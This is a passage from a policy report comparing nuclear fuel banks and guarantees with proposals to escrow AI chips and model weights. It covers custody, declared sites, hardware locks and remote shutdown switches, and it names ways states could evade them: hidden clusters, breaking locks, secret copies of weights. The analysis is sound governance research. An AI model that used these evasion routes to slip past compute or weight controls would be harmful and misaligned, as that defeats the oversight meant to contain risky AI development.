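- voluntary conversion of national plants to multinational ownership
- new plants under joint ownership, especially regional ones
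- a largely multilateral fuel industry, if nuclear power expanded a great deal

The group expected a country that accepted a supply guarantee to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, at least while its supply contract lasted. It did not think governments would make this compulsory any time soon. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the group read it as letting each country in good standing choose its own fuel cycle. A binding rule would therefore change the treaty's bargain. The group thought that countries without nuclear weapons would accept such a rule only if it applied to every country and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm.

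### The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan

The fuel bank was only a suggestion until September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, pledged $50 million to it. The pledge was backed by the investor Warren Buffett and made on condition that the IAEA approved the bank and its member states added $100 million in cash or uranium. The agency's board could not agree, and NTI extended its deadline three times. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the pledges that met the funding condition. The United States offered $49.54 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The donors' $150 million covers the bank's set-up and its estimated running costs until 2036.

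The board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, when Kazakhstan was the only country that had offered a site. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, and its Ulba plant in Oskemen, which some have suggested as a destination for Iran's uranium, has handled nuclear material for decades. The agency and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and Kazakhstan opened the store, a guarded warehouse of 880 square metres, two years later. The first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* reports that the second delivery, that December, completed the stock with 28 cylinders of Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant. Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state company, and the French company Orano had won the contract to supply the bank, which now holds 90 tonnes.

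The IAEA owns the uranium and decides who may buy it, but the Ulba plant stores it in its own warehouse and guards it under Kazakh law and the agency's standards. A legal paper in the UNIDIR volume, written before the agency chose a host, advised that the host agreement should protect the agency's property from search, confiscation and expropriation. A Kazakh government could still physically withhold the uranium, but it would have little reason to, because it has plenty of its own and would harm its reputation as an exporter.

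The bank's location is a more serious constraint. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in 2015 and later a transport contract with Tenex, the Russian state company that exports enriched uranium. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* describes this contract. Tenex would be carrying fuel to customers whose supplier had cut them off. If that supplier were Russia, the IAEA would have to send the uranium another way, probably through China.

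The IAEA sets five conditions for a sale:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot get it from the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The agency's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of the country's declared material.
- The agency's board is not considering any safeguards problem in the country.
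- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium.

The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the board informed. The country signs a supply agreement, in which it promises to use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel and not to enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent. After the country pays, the Ulba plant sends the cylinders by train towards a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel. The price is the full cost of restocking the bank, so sales don't deplete the reserve. If the crisis that cut off the buyer has also raised the price of uranium, the buyer pays the higher price, so the bank offers access to uranium without protecting buyers from high prices.

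The board has no vote on individual sales. UNIDIR, describing the same arrangement at Angarsk, calls this a key element of the assurance, because board members may include the governments that cut off the supply. But the fourth condition still gives the board influence over who can buy, because a majority that opened a safeguards case against a country would also disqualify it. The rule is sensible, since a country that is hiding material shouldn't receive 90 tonnes of enriched uranium. It also means that a country afraid of the board's majority can't fully rely on the bank.

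### Russia, the United States and Britain

Russia created its reserve first. It stores 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia and pays for the storage and inspections. The IAEA valued the uranium at roughly $250 million in 2010. When the IAEA's director general asks for uranium, Russia must deliver it to St Petersburg and issue the export licences. Ownership passes to the IAEA at the port and almost immediately on to the buyer, an arrangement the agency insisted on to limit its liability for accidents. The buyer pays the average market price over a period before delivery. Russia and the agency then discuss refilling the reserve, a weaker commitment than the Kazakh bank's rule. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice, and if they disagree about its meaning, the agreement provides only for consultations.

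The American reserve is the largest and the least independent. According to a 2011 notice in the Federal Register, the United States diluted 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium and kept about 230 tonnes of the resulting low-enriched uranium. A foreign power company can buy from the reserve only through an American supplier, which has to apply on its behalf, show that the market can't fill the gap, and obtain an export licence. The Energy Secretary decides, and the State Department must agree to any foreign use. The buyer's country needs "good nonproliferation credentials", a phrase the notice does not define. American power stations can also apply.

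The British scheme involves no stock of uranium. The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains a model agreement between a supplier government, a recipient government and the agency. The supplier promises not to block an existing contract for enriched uranium unless its international obligations or published export standards require it to. If the recipient breaks the terms, the supplier can demand the uranium back, together with any plutonium made from it. The agreement lasts up to three years, although a power reactor runs for decades.

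| Guarantee | Stock | Title | Trigger | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes | IAEA, until sale | Exceptional disruption, with no other source available | The director general, applying the board's conditions |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | 120 tonnes | Russia, until delivery at St Petersburg | Disruption that is not technical or commercial | The director general; Russia could withhold delivery in breach of the agreement |
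| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes | United States, until sale to an American company | Disruption that the market cannot fix | The Energy Secretary, the State Department and the export licensing body |
| British assurance | None | Passes under the ordinary supply contract | None; the promise applies from the start | The supplier government, under its obligations and published standards |

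A suspicious government would probably trust the Kazakh bank most, because the supplier countries do not own its uranium and have no formal veto over a sale. It would have most reason to doubt the American reserve, because the United States owns that uranium and decides case by case whether to release it.

No country seems to have tested any of these guarantees. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the Ulba plant as saying that no country has requested uranium since the bank opened in December 2019. Neither Russia nor the United States appears to have announced a sale from its reserve to a country that had lost its supplier, and no government seems to have announced an agreement on the British model. An unused reserve may still be useful if it deters suppliers from cutting countries off, but there has been no clear case of a supplier threatening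 a cutoff and then holding back. The simpler explanation for the lack of use is that eligible countries have been able to buy fuel elsewhere.

### The right to enrich

The IAEA board approved Russia's Angarsk reserve in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions, and the Kazakh bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. Many developing countries saw all such plans as attempts to take away their rights under Article IV, and they had some reason to. An American proposal of 2005 and another from six supplier governments in 2006 would have served only countries that gave up enrichment. Russia's first draft for a shared enrichment centre at Angarsk, a company separate from the reserve, was open only to countries without enrichment plants. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and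 Ukraine told the IAEA that they would not renounce the right to enrich, and Russia dropped the condition shortly before signing.

The reserves therefore exist because their founders dropped half of the original bargain, the requirement that buyers renounce enrichment. The Kazakh bank doesn't affect a country's right to build its own enrichment plant, according to the IAEA Bulletin. A buyer promises only not to enrich the uranium it receives. It doesn't have to accept the Additional Protocol either, although the 2005 expert group had wanted that. This concession was probably unavoidable, because the board might never have approved a bank that required renunciation. The founders could still hope that a country sure of its fuel would choose not to build a plant.

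In 2009 the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a binding agreement with the United States, which opened the way to American nuclear trade. This was a year before the IAEA approved the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, and the Emirates now buys its fuel on the market. Its political relationship with Washington was the guarantee that mattered. The agreement also lets the Emirates seek new terms if the United States gives another country in the region a better deal.

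### Does the market already do the job?

The expert group acknowledged that the uranium market worked well. Over two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment services from three companies. Enrichment plants could produce more than customers wanted. The group said the industry would already have set up a fuel bank if doing so could have raised its profits.

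This argument also counts against national enrichment plants. UNIDIR notes that most countries new to nuclear power lack the technology to build one, and their demand is too small to justify it economically. Yet a market can't protect a customer from governments acting together, and the reserves exist for that case.

The market has also become less open since 2005. The United States banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium in 2024. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the US nuclear industry depends largely on foreign enrichers and that supply may not keep up with demand as new reactors open. The Angarsk reserve's current terms exclude commercial disruptions, so it would not help a country outbid by richer buyers. The Kazakh bank's "exceptional circumstances" might cover such a case, but the director general would have to decide.

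### From uranium to finished fuel

A power station can't directly use the uranium in any of these reserves. The reserves hold hexafluoride, which a factory has to convert to oxide powder, press into pellets, load into metal tubes and bundle into assemblies. Each type of reactor needs its own assembly design. If the only company that makes the right assembly refuses to supply it, a shipment of hexafluoride from Kazakhstan doesn't help. Iran had this problem with its research reactor in 2010.

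Ukraine has had the most serious dispute with a fuel supplier in recent years. Its 15 Soviet-designed reactors used to depend on Russian fuel assemblies, but it had spent years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 testing assemblies made by the American company Westinghouse. This second source of finished fuel, rather than any uranium reserve, let Ukraine stop buying from Russia. Ukraine also held a tenth of the shared enrichment centre at Angarsk, but the share was of little use once Ukraine was at war with Russia, the majority owner. Even in peacetime, it would have guaranteed only enough enrichment for about half of one reactor's annual refuelling.

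The expert group rejected the idea of storing finished fuel assemblies. Manufacturers tailor assemblies to the design and operating history of a particular reactor, and keep improving them, so a stockpile would soon be out of date. Pellets also vary with the type of reactor. The reserves use uranium hexafluoride because it keeps well and suits almost every customer.

Uranium hexafluoride is also the easiest form of uranium to enrich further. At the 1,200 kg that Barzashka and Oelrich give for one crude bomb, the Kazakh bank holds enough feed for about 75 bombs. The cylinders would normally go straight to a fuel factory, often in a third country, so the buyer would receive only finished assemblies. This reduces the danger of a bomb but gives another government the power to block delivery. The British proposal mentioned that a similar promise might later cover fuel fabrication, and Ukraine's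 experience suggests that this would be more useful than another store of uranium.

### A reserve for one reactor

The Kazakh bank holds enough uranium to run one large reactor of 1,000 megawatts, according to Enerdata, an energy research company. Russia described its reserve as two fuel loads for a reactor of that size, and the American government counts its own as about six reloads. Together, the three reserves could refuel roughly ten large reactors once. The world had 440 reactors in 2011, and Ukraine alone could use up all three reserves in one round of refuelling.

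A fuel reserve is meant to keep a reactor running until its owner finds another supplier or settles the dispute, and one reload lasts a year or more. This protects a country with one or two reactors, which also has the weakest economic case for a national enrichment plant. A country with twenty reactors gets almost nothing from the reserve and has enough demand to make its own plant worthwhile. The guarantee therefore works best for the countries least tempted to enrich. Larger reserves would help, but the reserves' owners would have to tie up more money, and commercial suppliers would worry about stocks large enough to affect prices.

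### Joint enrichment for Iran

In late 2005 Russia offered Iran a share in a joint company that would enrich Iranian uranium in Russia. Iran would still have converted its ore concentrate into hexafluoride, the step before enrichment, but Russia would have kept the centrifuges and the knowledge of how to build them. The United States and the European governments then negotiating with Iran supported the idea. In January 2006 Iran broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz to resume enrichment research. Two weeks later President Putin proposed a worldwide network of shared fuel centres, which led to the centre at Angarsk. In February Iranian and Russian officials announced an agreement in principle, but Iran insisted on continuing some enrichment at home. In March its foreign ministry said the plan was no longer on the agenda, and in April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade.

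The offer would have given Iran little that it lacked. Russia was building Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, and had already contracted to supply the fuel. Iran would mainly have gained a way out of the dispute over Natanz, while remaining dependent on Russia. Iran also remembered its investment in Eurodif, the French enrichment company that refused it fuel after the revolution. The 2005 expert group praised Eurodif as a multinational success because the technology stayed in one country while the partners received enriched uranium. For Iran, the same arrangement was evidence that a foreign shareholder can lose both its money and its fuel.

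The idea returned in 2025 in a regional form. In May, press reports described an Iranian suggestion that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates join its enrichment programme. At the end of the month the United States sent Iran, through Oman, a written proposal that reportedly included a regional consortium. The United States wanted the consortium to replace Iranian enrichment, perhaps after an interim period, while Iran wanted foreign partners in a plant on its own soil. On 4 June the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal and defended enrichment in Iran, nine days before Israel attacked the country.

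Location matters more than ownership, because a plant's breakout time is the same whoever owns it. Foreign staff might notice a diversion sooner, but IAEA inspectors can also detect one. According to the expert group, the main danger in any joint plant is that the host could expel its partners and run the plant alone. A consortium plant in Oman or the Emirates would avoid that danger if Iran closed its own plants.

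Israel and the United States would be more reluctant to bomb a joint plant inside Iran if Saudi and Emirati engineers worked there, an advantage that the American proposal ignored. Iran now cites fear of attack as a reason for keeping its uranium at home, and a joint plant would address that fear, whereas a fuel guarantee would not. But Gulf governments have reason to be wary of sending staff whose presence is meant to deter an attack, especially since Iran fired at their territory in 2026.

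In February 2026, shortly before the second war, an unnamed Iranian official told Reuters that Iran could seriously consider a regional consortium if the United States recognised its right to enrich. The smaller deal that Qatar and Pakistan proposed that November would let Iran keep enriching, so the mediators seem to have stopped asking it to rely on foreign fuel.

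## Can computing power be placed in escrow?

A government could give up control of AI chips more easily than uranium, because it could keep using them over a network while another country held them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States do this to reassure rivals who fear what it might do with advanced AI. Chips also cost enough to serve as collateral, unlike uranium and nerve agents. But they lose much of their value within a few years, and the country holding them might prefer to keep them. If AI made cheating very profitable, the deposit might also have to be larger than any government would accept. The published proposals come from researchers, and no government or AI laboratory appears to have taken one up by late 2026.

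### What chips share with uranium

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, meaning specialised chips and their running time. Anyone with access to data or algorithms can copy them in minutes without removing the original, whereas a chip can be in only one place at a time. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, regard chips as perhaps the best point of control for an AI agreement, because inspectors can count them and very few companies make them.

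*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how few companies the supply of AI chips depends on. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and it probably makes most of those for AI in two or three plants. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more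 to rebuild.

Chips are harder to control than uranium in one respect. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by its enrichment, but the same chip can forecast the weather, answer a student's questions or help design a weapon. The nearest counterpart to low-enriched uranium would be a chip that can run a finished AI model (inference) but not train a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher et al., 2025) reports that manufacturers already sell chips designed mainly for inference, but that a determined owner could probably train models on them too. The paper suggests connecting ordinary chips with slow cables, because training with the methods of 2025 needed much faster links than inference did.

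Chips are also easier to deposit than uranium because their owner can still use them from another continent, as cloud customers do. Iran couldn't have run its research reactor on uranium held in Turkey.

### The escrow proposal

Patell and Guest consider a future in which rival governments attack the United States pre-emptively because they fear that AI will let it threaten their survival. They think it is far from clear that AI could give any country so much power, but the fear alone might start a war, so they ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use such power to threaten other states' survival.

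Public vows put a government's reputation at stake, but a country that dominated all the others would care much less about its reputation. Spending money merely to show good faith doesn't work either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would pay as readily as a restrained one. Patell and Guest see more promise in what the political scientist Kai Quek calls reducible costs, which a government pays at the start and can recover later, depending on what it does. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which costs money now but reduces losses in a later war. With an escrow, by contrast, the government recovers its deposit by keeping the peace.

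Under their scheme, the United States would house a significant number of AI chips in a jurisdiction it had little control over, and would use them remotely to train and run AI. If it broke its promise, the host might be able to seize or destroy the chips. In their formal model, even an aggressive government keeps its promise if the deposit is worth at least as much as the government would gain by breaking the promise. This is essentially the condition p × D > G, with forfeiture certain.

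The deposit would not slow American AI, since the chips' owner could keep using them. The United States could train a powerful model on them and then run it at home. The chips would serve only as a pledge, whereas shipping Iran's uranium to Russia in 2015 lengthened the time Iran needed to build a bomb.

### Returning the deposit

If the deposit is due back on any fixed date, the depositor could keep its promise until the last chip was home and attack the next day. Letting the owner use its chips remotely removes most of this problem, because it can then leave them abroad indefinitely. Patell and Guest also suggest returning the deposit a set time after the United States reaches some milestone in AI. That would give other countries a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

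The rule would still need a definition of a breach. A promise not to threaten another state's survival is much vaguer than a 300 kg limit on uranium, and a cyberattack or covert operation might be hard to trace. The host would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the United States had done something that justified destroying billions of dollars' worth of its property.

### How large the deposit would have to be

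Patell and Guest worry most that the deposit would be too small, because AI powerful enough to tempt a government into cheating might also make it so rich that a deposit that looks enormous today would seem trivial. The table applies p × D > G to three invented cases. It converts each deposit into H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, using Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16.

| Case | Gain from cheating (G) | Chance of forfeiture (p) | Deposit must exceed | Number of H100s |
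|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain | $40 billion | 0.5 | $80 billion | 2.6 million |
| AI multiplies the gain by ten | $400 billion | 0.5 | $800 billion | 26 million |
| The same, and the cheat can often recapture the chips | $400 billion | 0.2 | $2,000 billion | 64 million |

Harack and colleagues estimate that the world had a few million cutting-edge AI chips in 2025. On these figures, even a modest gain would require depositing about that many, and the other two cases would require many times more.

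Two considerations make the outlook less bleak. The chips may be worth more to their owner than their price, since a government in the middle of a race could not quickly buy replacements from fully booked factories. The same AI that raised the gain from cheating would also make the chips that run it more valuable, so chips should keep up with G better than money would, at least until AI helps their owner make more of them cheaply. Patell and Guest also suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, and depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts.

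A rival also doesn't have to be certain that it won't be betrayed. In Patell and Guest's model, it weighs the harm of attacking now against the risk of being overrun later. If a war would do it 10 units of harm and being overrun would do it 100, it holds back as long as it puts the chance of betrayal below 10 percent. A deposit too small to restrain the most aggressive president imaginable might still bring that chance down from 15 percent to 8. The rival would still have to allow for elections, which could replace the government that made the deposit with one that has different aims.

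An honest owner also has reason to fear making a very large deposit. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the host keeps or destroys the chips without good reason. In the table's middle case, the tighter condition, (p − q) × D > G, raises the necessary deposit to about $890 billion. An honest United States would then expect to lose about $44 billion, so it would have to value the promise at more than that.

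### Taking the deposit back by force

A government with AI strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might also be able to recover its chips by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the host destroy the chips as soon as it sees an attack on another country. The attacker would then have to strike its victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

Chips suit this purpose better than nuclear material because a host could wreck a hall full of them in minutes without contaminating anything. But the host would have to be willing to do it. The Security Council did nothing after North Korea cut the seals at Yongbyon, and it never imposed the penalties it had threatened against Syria. A small country would have even more reason to hesitate before provoking a newly dominant United States, and the American government would know that.

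Patell and Guest therefore consider removing the host's discretion. Under what they call automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would itself lock or destroy important assets, such as the power supply of military data centres. They compare this to the 2015 Iran deal, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Automation makes forfeiture more certain but makes a mistake more harmful. A rival could try to fake the evidence, and the heavier the penalty, the more proof the United States would demand before agreeing to the scheme.

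### Neutral data centres, declared sites and locks

The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe resembles an escrow, but it would be used to check AI work rather than to hold chips. The states would keep their working chips at home and install simple verification hardware beside them. They would set up the shared centre in a neutral place, and both would check its equipment, staff and physical security. One state would bring in records of its AI work, and the other would bring in software to test them against the agreed rules.

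Both sides could read the testing code before it ran, and features of recent chips would keep each side's secrets from the other. If people had to look at the records, they could report only a yes or no for each judgement. For extreme security, the states could cut the building off from all outside networks.

The building would let each state check whether the other was complying, and neither would lose much if the host seized it. It is therefore a tool for inspection, closer to IAEA technicians comparing seals in Vienna than to uranium stored in Turkey. Patell and Guest mention it as an idea similar to theirs. An escrow could borrow its methods, since both the owner and its rivals would need to confirm how many chips the host held and that nobody had altered them.

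The MIRI draft would gather chips under inspection on a far larger scale. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training AI models above a set size. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

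Governments would update a register of the clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the coalition certified its destruction, which closes a loophole Syria used to account for missing bombs. Inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing, and where they couldn't be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

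The chips would mostly remain in their owner's country, so a government that expelled the inspectors would still have them, as North Korea still had its fuel rods. Scher and colleagues answer that chips in a few known places are easier for others to disable. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest that rivals could agree to develop AI only in large data centres at known locations, while letting each other hide smaller ones for running it. A state that left the agreement would risk losing its development sites. This deterrent needs no custodian, but rivals could carry it out only by sabotage or attack, which custody is supposed to make less likely.

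A lock built into a chip could enforce a rule wherever the chip was. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks. New rules would need electronic signatures from all, or a large majority, of the governments in the agreement. A country that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing chips without the lock, but this would take long enough for others to react. The MIRI draft includes a cruder version, a remote switch that would let the coalition's governing council turn off chips whose use it could not verify.

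| Proposal | Where the working chips are | Who can stop them | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patell and Guest's escrow | Abroad, with a host the owner doesn't control | The host, by seizing or destroying them | Custody |
| Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre | At home; only the checking happens on neutral ground | The owner | Inspection |
| Scher and colleagues' declared sites | Mostly at home, in registered buildings | The owner, when the coalition requires it, or the coalition if chips have a remote switch | Inspection, possibly with a lock |
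| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Anywhere | The chip, under rules that governments sign jointly | Remote lock |

Because the owner keeps a locked chip, no host can steal its output or betray the owner to rivals. But the owner then has years to work on breaking the lock. A government would also need to be sure that the other side's chips contained no secret way around the rules. Harack and colleagues point out that this would mean watching leading companies design and make their chips, which would expose valuable trade secrets.

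Replacing existing chips with ones that have new locks would also take years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks that could withstand a capable state, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the mechanisms that international proposals rely on still don't exist in a form that governments could use.

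### Hidden chips

Syria kept enough undeclared sarin for further attacks, and a government could similarly keep undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

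How much a hidden cluster matters depends on what was promised. The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, slightly less than some models near the leading edge used in 2025. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need two years for a run of that size. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000, which inspectors might well miss, could break the rule in about 12 days. The same cluster would need 32 years for a run a thousand times larger. A promise to avoid only very large runs could therefore survive some concealment, much as a few kilograms of hidden uranium would not give Iran a bomb.

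Undeclared chips matter for Patell and Guest's escrow because a government with a large secret reserve would be hurt less by losing its deposit than its rivals believed.

### Ageing chips and better algorithms

Stored uranium keeps practically all its value for decades, but AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years. If a $100 billion deposit of chips lost a third of its value each year, it would be worth $67 billion after one year. In the table's first case, the deposit had to exceed $80 billion to deter cheating, so it would stop doing so within the first year unless the owner kept adding about $33 billion of chips a year.

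One advantage of this is that nobody would need to decide when to return the deposit. An owner that wanted to leave could stop replacing its chips, and the deposit would gradually lose its value. Its rivals would notice the missed delivery long before the deposit became worthless.

Better algorithms cause a different problem for any scheme that relies on delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a forbidden project needs 90,000 chips for a year, and a government has handed over all but 10,000 of its chips. The project would take nine years. If it started a year later, with better algorithms, it would take three years, and if it started a year after that, only one. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink, which is why a limit of 300 kg could serve for 15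 years. A limit on chips would have to fall every year, and Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is probably the least acceptable part of their draft.

Better algorithms could also reduce a deposit's value as collateral, since an owner that needs a third as many chips for the same work will miss the rest less. That assumes the owner has no new work for those chips, but so far AI companies have easily found more.

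### The host's temptation

A host with several million AI chips would hold one of the world's most valuable stores of equipment, whereas Iran's uranium and Syria's chemicals were hardly worth stealing. Raub's distinction between a hostage's value to its owner and its value to the holder therefore matters much more for chips than it did for uranium. Harack and colleagues note that a state leaving an agreement might seize any resources on its territory.

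The host would control the chips' electricity, cooling water and cables, so it could threaten to cut these off during an unrelated dispute without seizing the chips. Its physical access might also let it steal data from the chips or alter what they do. The owner would therefore keep its most sensitive work at home, making the chips abroad less valuable to it and weakening the pledge.

Dividing the chips among several hosts would reduce what any one of them could gain, though an owner that cheated could then try to intimidate them separately. It may be better to combine custody with a lock that lets the chips run only with the owner's electronic signature, so that the host could destroy them but not use them. The owner would still lose all the chips by cheating, and the host would gain nothing by inventing a breach. Such a lock would need to resist a host with unlimited physical access, and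 engineers have not yet solved that problem.

Choosing a host would be difficult, because an ally of the United States might never carry out the forfeiture and an ally of China might be too eager to. Patell and Guest don't name a candidate.

### Guaranteed access as a fuel bank

A fuel bank for AI would guarantee computing power to countries that might otherwise build their own chip industry or train dangerous models. Chips correspond to reactor fuel, and the factories and machines that make them to enrichment plants.

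Similarly, the MIRI draft would normally let members buy chips from one another, but selling them chipmaking equipment would need the unanimous consent of the governing council. The concern is that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Countries outside the agreement could expect to get neither chips nor equipment, so access to chips would be a reason to join. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would also withhold the best chips from countries that stay out. Such shared restrictions last only while the suppliers agree, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that they seem difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break away.

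Withholding chips from outsiders gives members no guarantee of their own supply. The MIRI draft requires the coalition's technical body to approve each transfer of chips and lets the United States and China each veto its decisions, a power that the IAEA's board lacks over individual sales from the uranium bank in Kazakhstan. The draft would do little to reassure a country that feared being cut off by the United States or China. The hardware-enabled scheme might offer more assurance, because it would give a wider group of states both access to AI and some say over its development.

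A guarantee of computing power could provide remote access or delivered chips. A supplier can end remote access in seconds, whereas one load of reactor fuel lasts a year or more after delivery. Delivered chips would protect the recipient for several years, but the recipient could also misuse them. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to share chips workable today only if the supplier can tolerate that risk. A bank could not store chips for a crisis, as the bank in Kazakhstan stores uranium, because they would be out of date when the crisis came. It would do better to run them continuously, sell computing time on them, and promise members priority in an emergency.

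As with uranium, the guarantee would appeal most to countries that were never going to build their own industry, and making advanced chips is beyond almost every country. China would be much harder to persuade, because it has a growing chip industry and more reason than most to fear being cut off.

### What governments have discussed

Negotiations over the custody of chips do not seem to have begun. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, places international proposals on computing power at a conceptual or early negotiation stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce agreements through hardware, but excludes from its scope legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which an escrow abroad would raise first. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a scheme today, and they are not sure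 that it should. Scher and colleagues say that their draft lacks political support.

The main official talks are between the United States and China. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes almost identical statements from both governments, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions chips or any form of custody.

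Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a way to notify each other of AI incidents, but not to reach a comprehensive agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relations.

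## Can model weights be placed in escrow?

A developer that deposits an AI model's weights with a custodian can keep a perfect copy, and nobody can yet prove that it hasn't. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code that runs them they make up the model. Because the developer may still have a copy, a deposit doesn't slow it down if it breaks its promise, whereas shipping uranium abroad can delay a country by months. A deposit could still show which model inspectors tested, give a rival access if the developer defaults, or preserve a model after its withdrawal from use. Escrow companies already hold AI models to protect business customers, but governments that distrust each other would need more secure hardware than exists today. The lead that a model gives its owner may also last only a few months.

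### A file and its copies

The weights of the top freely downloadable models come to about one terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send in under 15 minutes. Training also leaves copies behind, because developers run many instances of a model on different chips at once and regularly save its current state. Barnett, who works at MIRI, doubts that even tamper-proof logs of a training run would account for every copy, because someone could still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, which would be much easier for the developer than for a thief. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

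Inspectors who suspect that a country has hidden uranium can compare its declaration with what its mines and plants could have produced. They can't do this for weights, because making a second copy uses up nothing measurable. Harack and colleagues find the same difficulty in monitoring an AI project's staff, where a government can easily hand over information but can hardly prove that it is complete.

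Cryptography doesn't solve this problem either. *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a way for a user with a personalised model on their own device to prove that they have removed the influence of certain data from it. Anyone can then check that later answers come from the corrected model, but the proof doesn't show that the old version was erased, and an archived copy may remain on the device.

Shipping most of Iran's uranium abroad raised its time to a bomb from one month to nine. A developer that kept a hidden copy of its weights could load them in minutes. Barnett adds that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run, so limits on chips would not stop the developer from using the copy.

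If a government deleted every copy of a model's weights, it would need time to train the model again, but less each year. Suppose retraining on all its chips would take six months at first. Better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. After one year, retraining would take two months at the low estimate and three days at the high one. Both are shorter than the four months that other governments needed to detect and respond in the uranium example, so the deletion would no longer protect them.

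### What a deposit could still do

Three uses of a deposit survive the copying problem, because none of them needs the custodian to hold the only copy.

| Use of the deposit | Must it be the only copy? | Does its value fade? | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing which model inspectors tested | No | Hardly | The developer runs a different model in secret |
| Giving a rival access after a default | No | Yes, as newer models appear | An incomplete or outdated deposit |
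| Preserving a withdrawn model | No | Slowly | Missing code, or no machines that can run it |
| Delaying the depositor | Yes | Yes | Any hidden copy |

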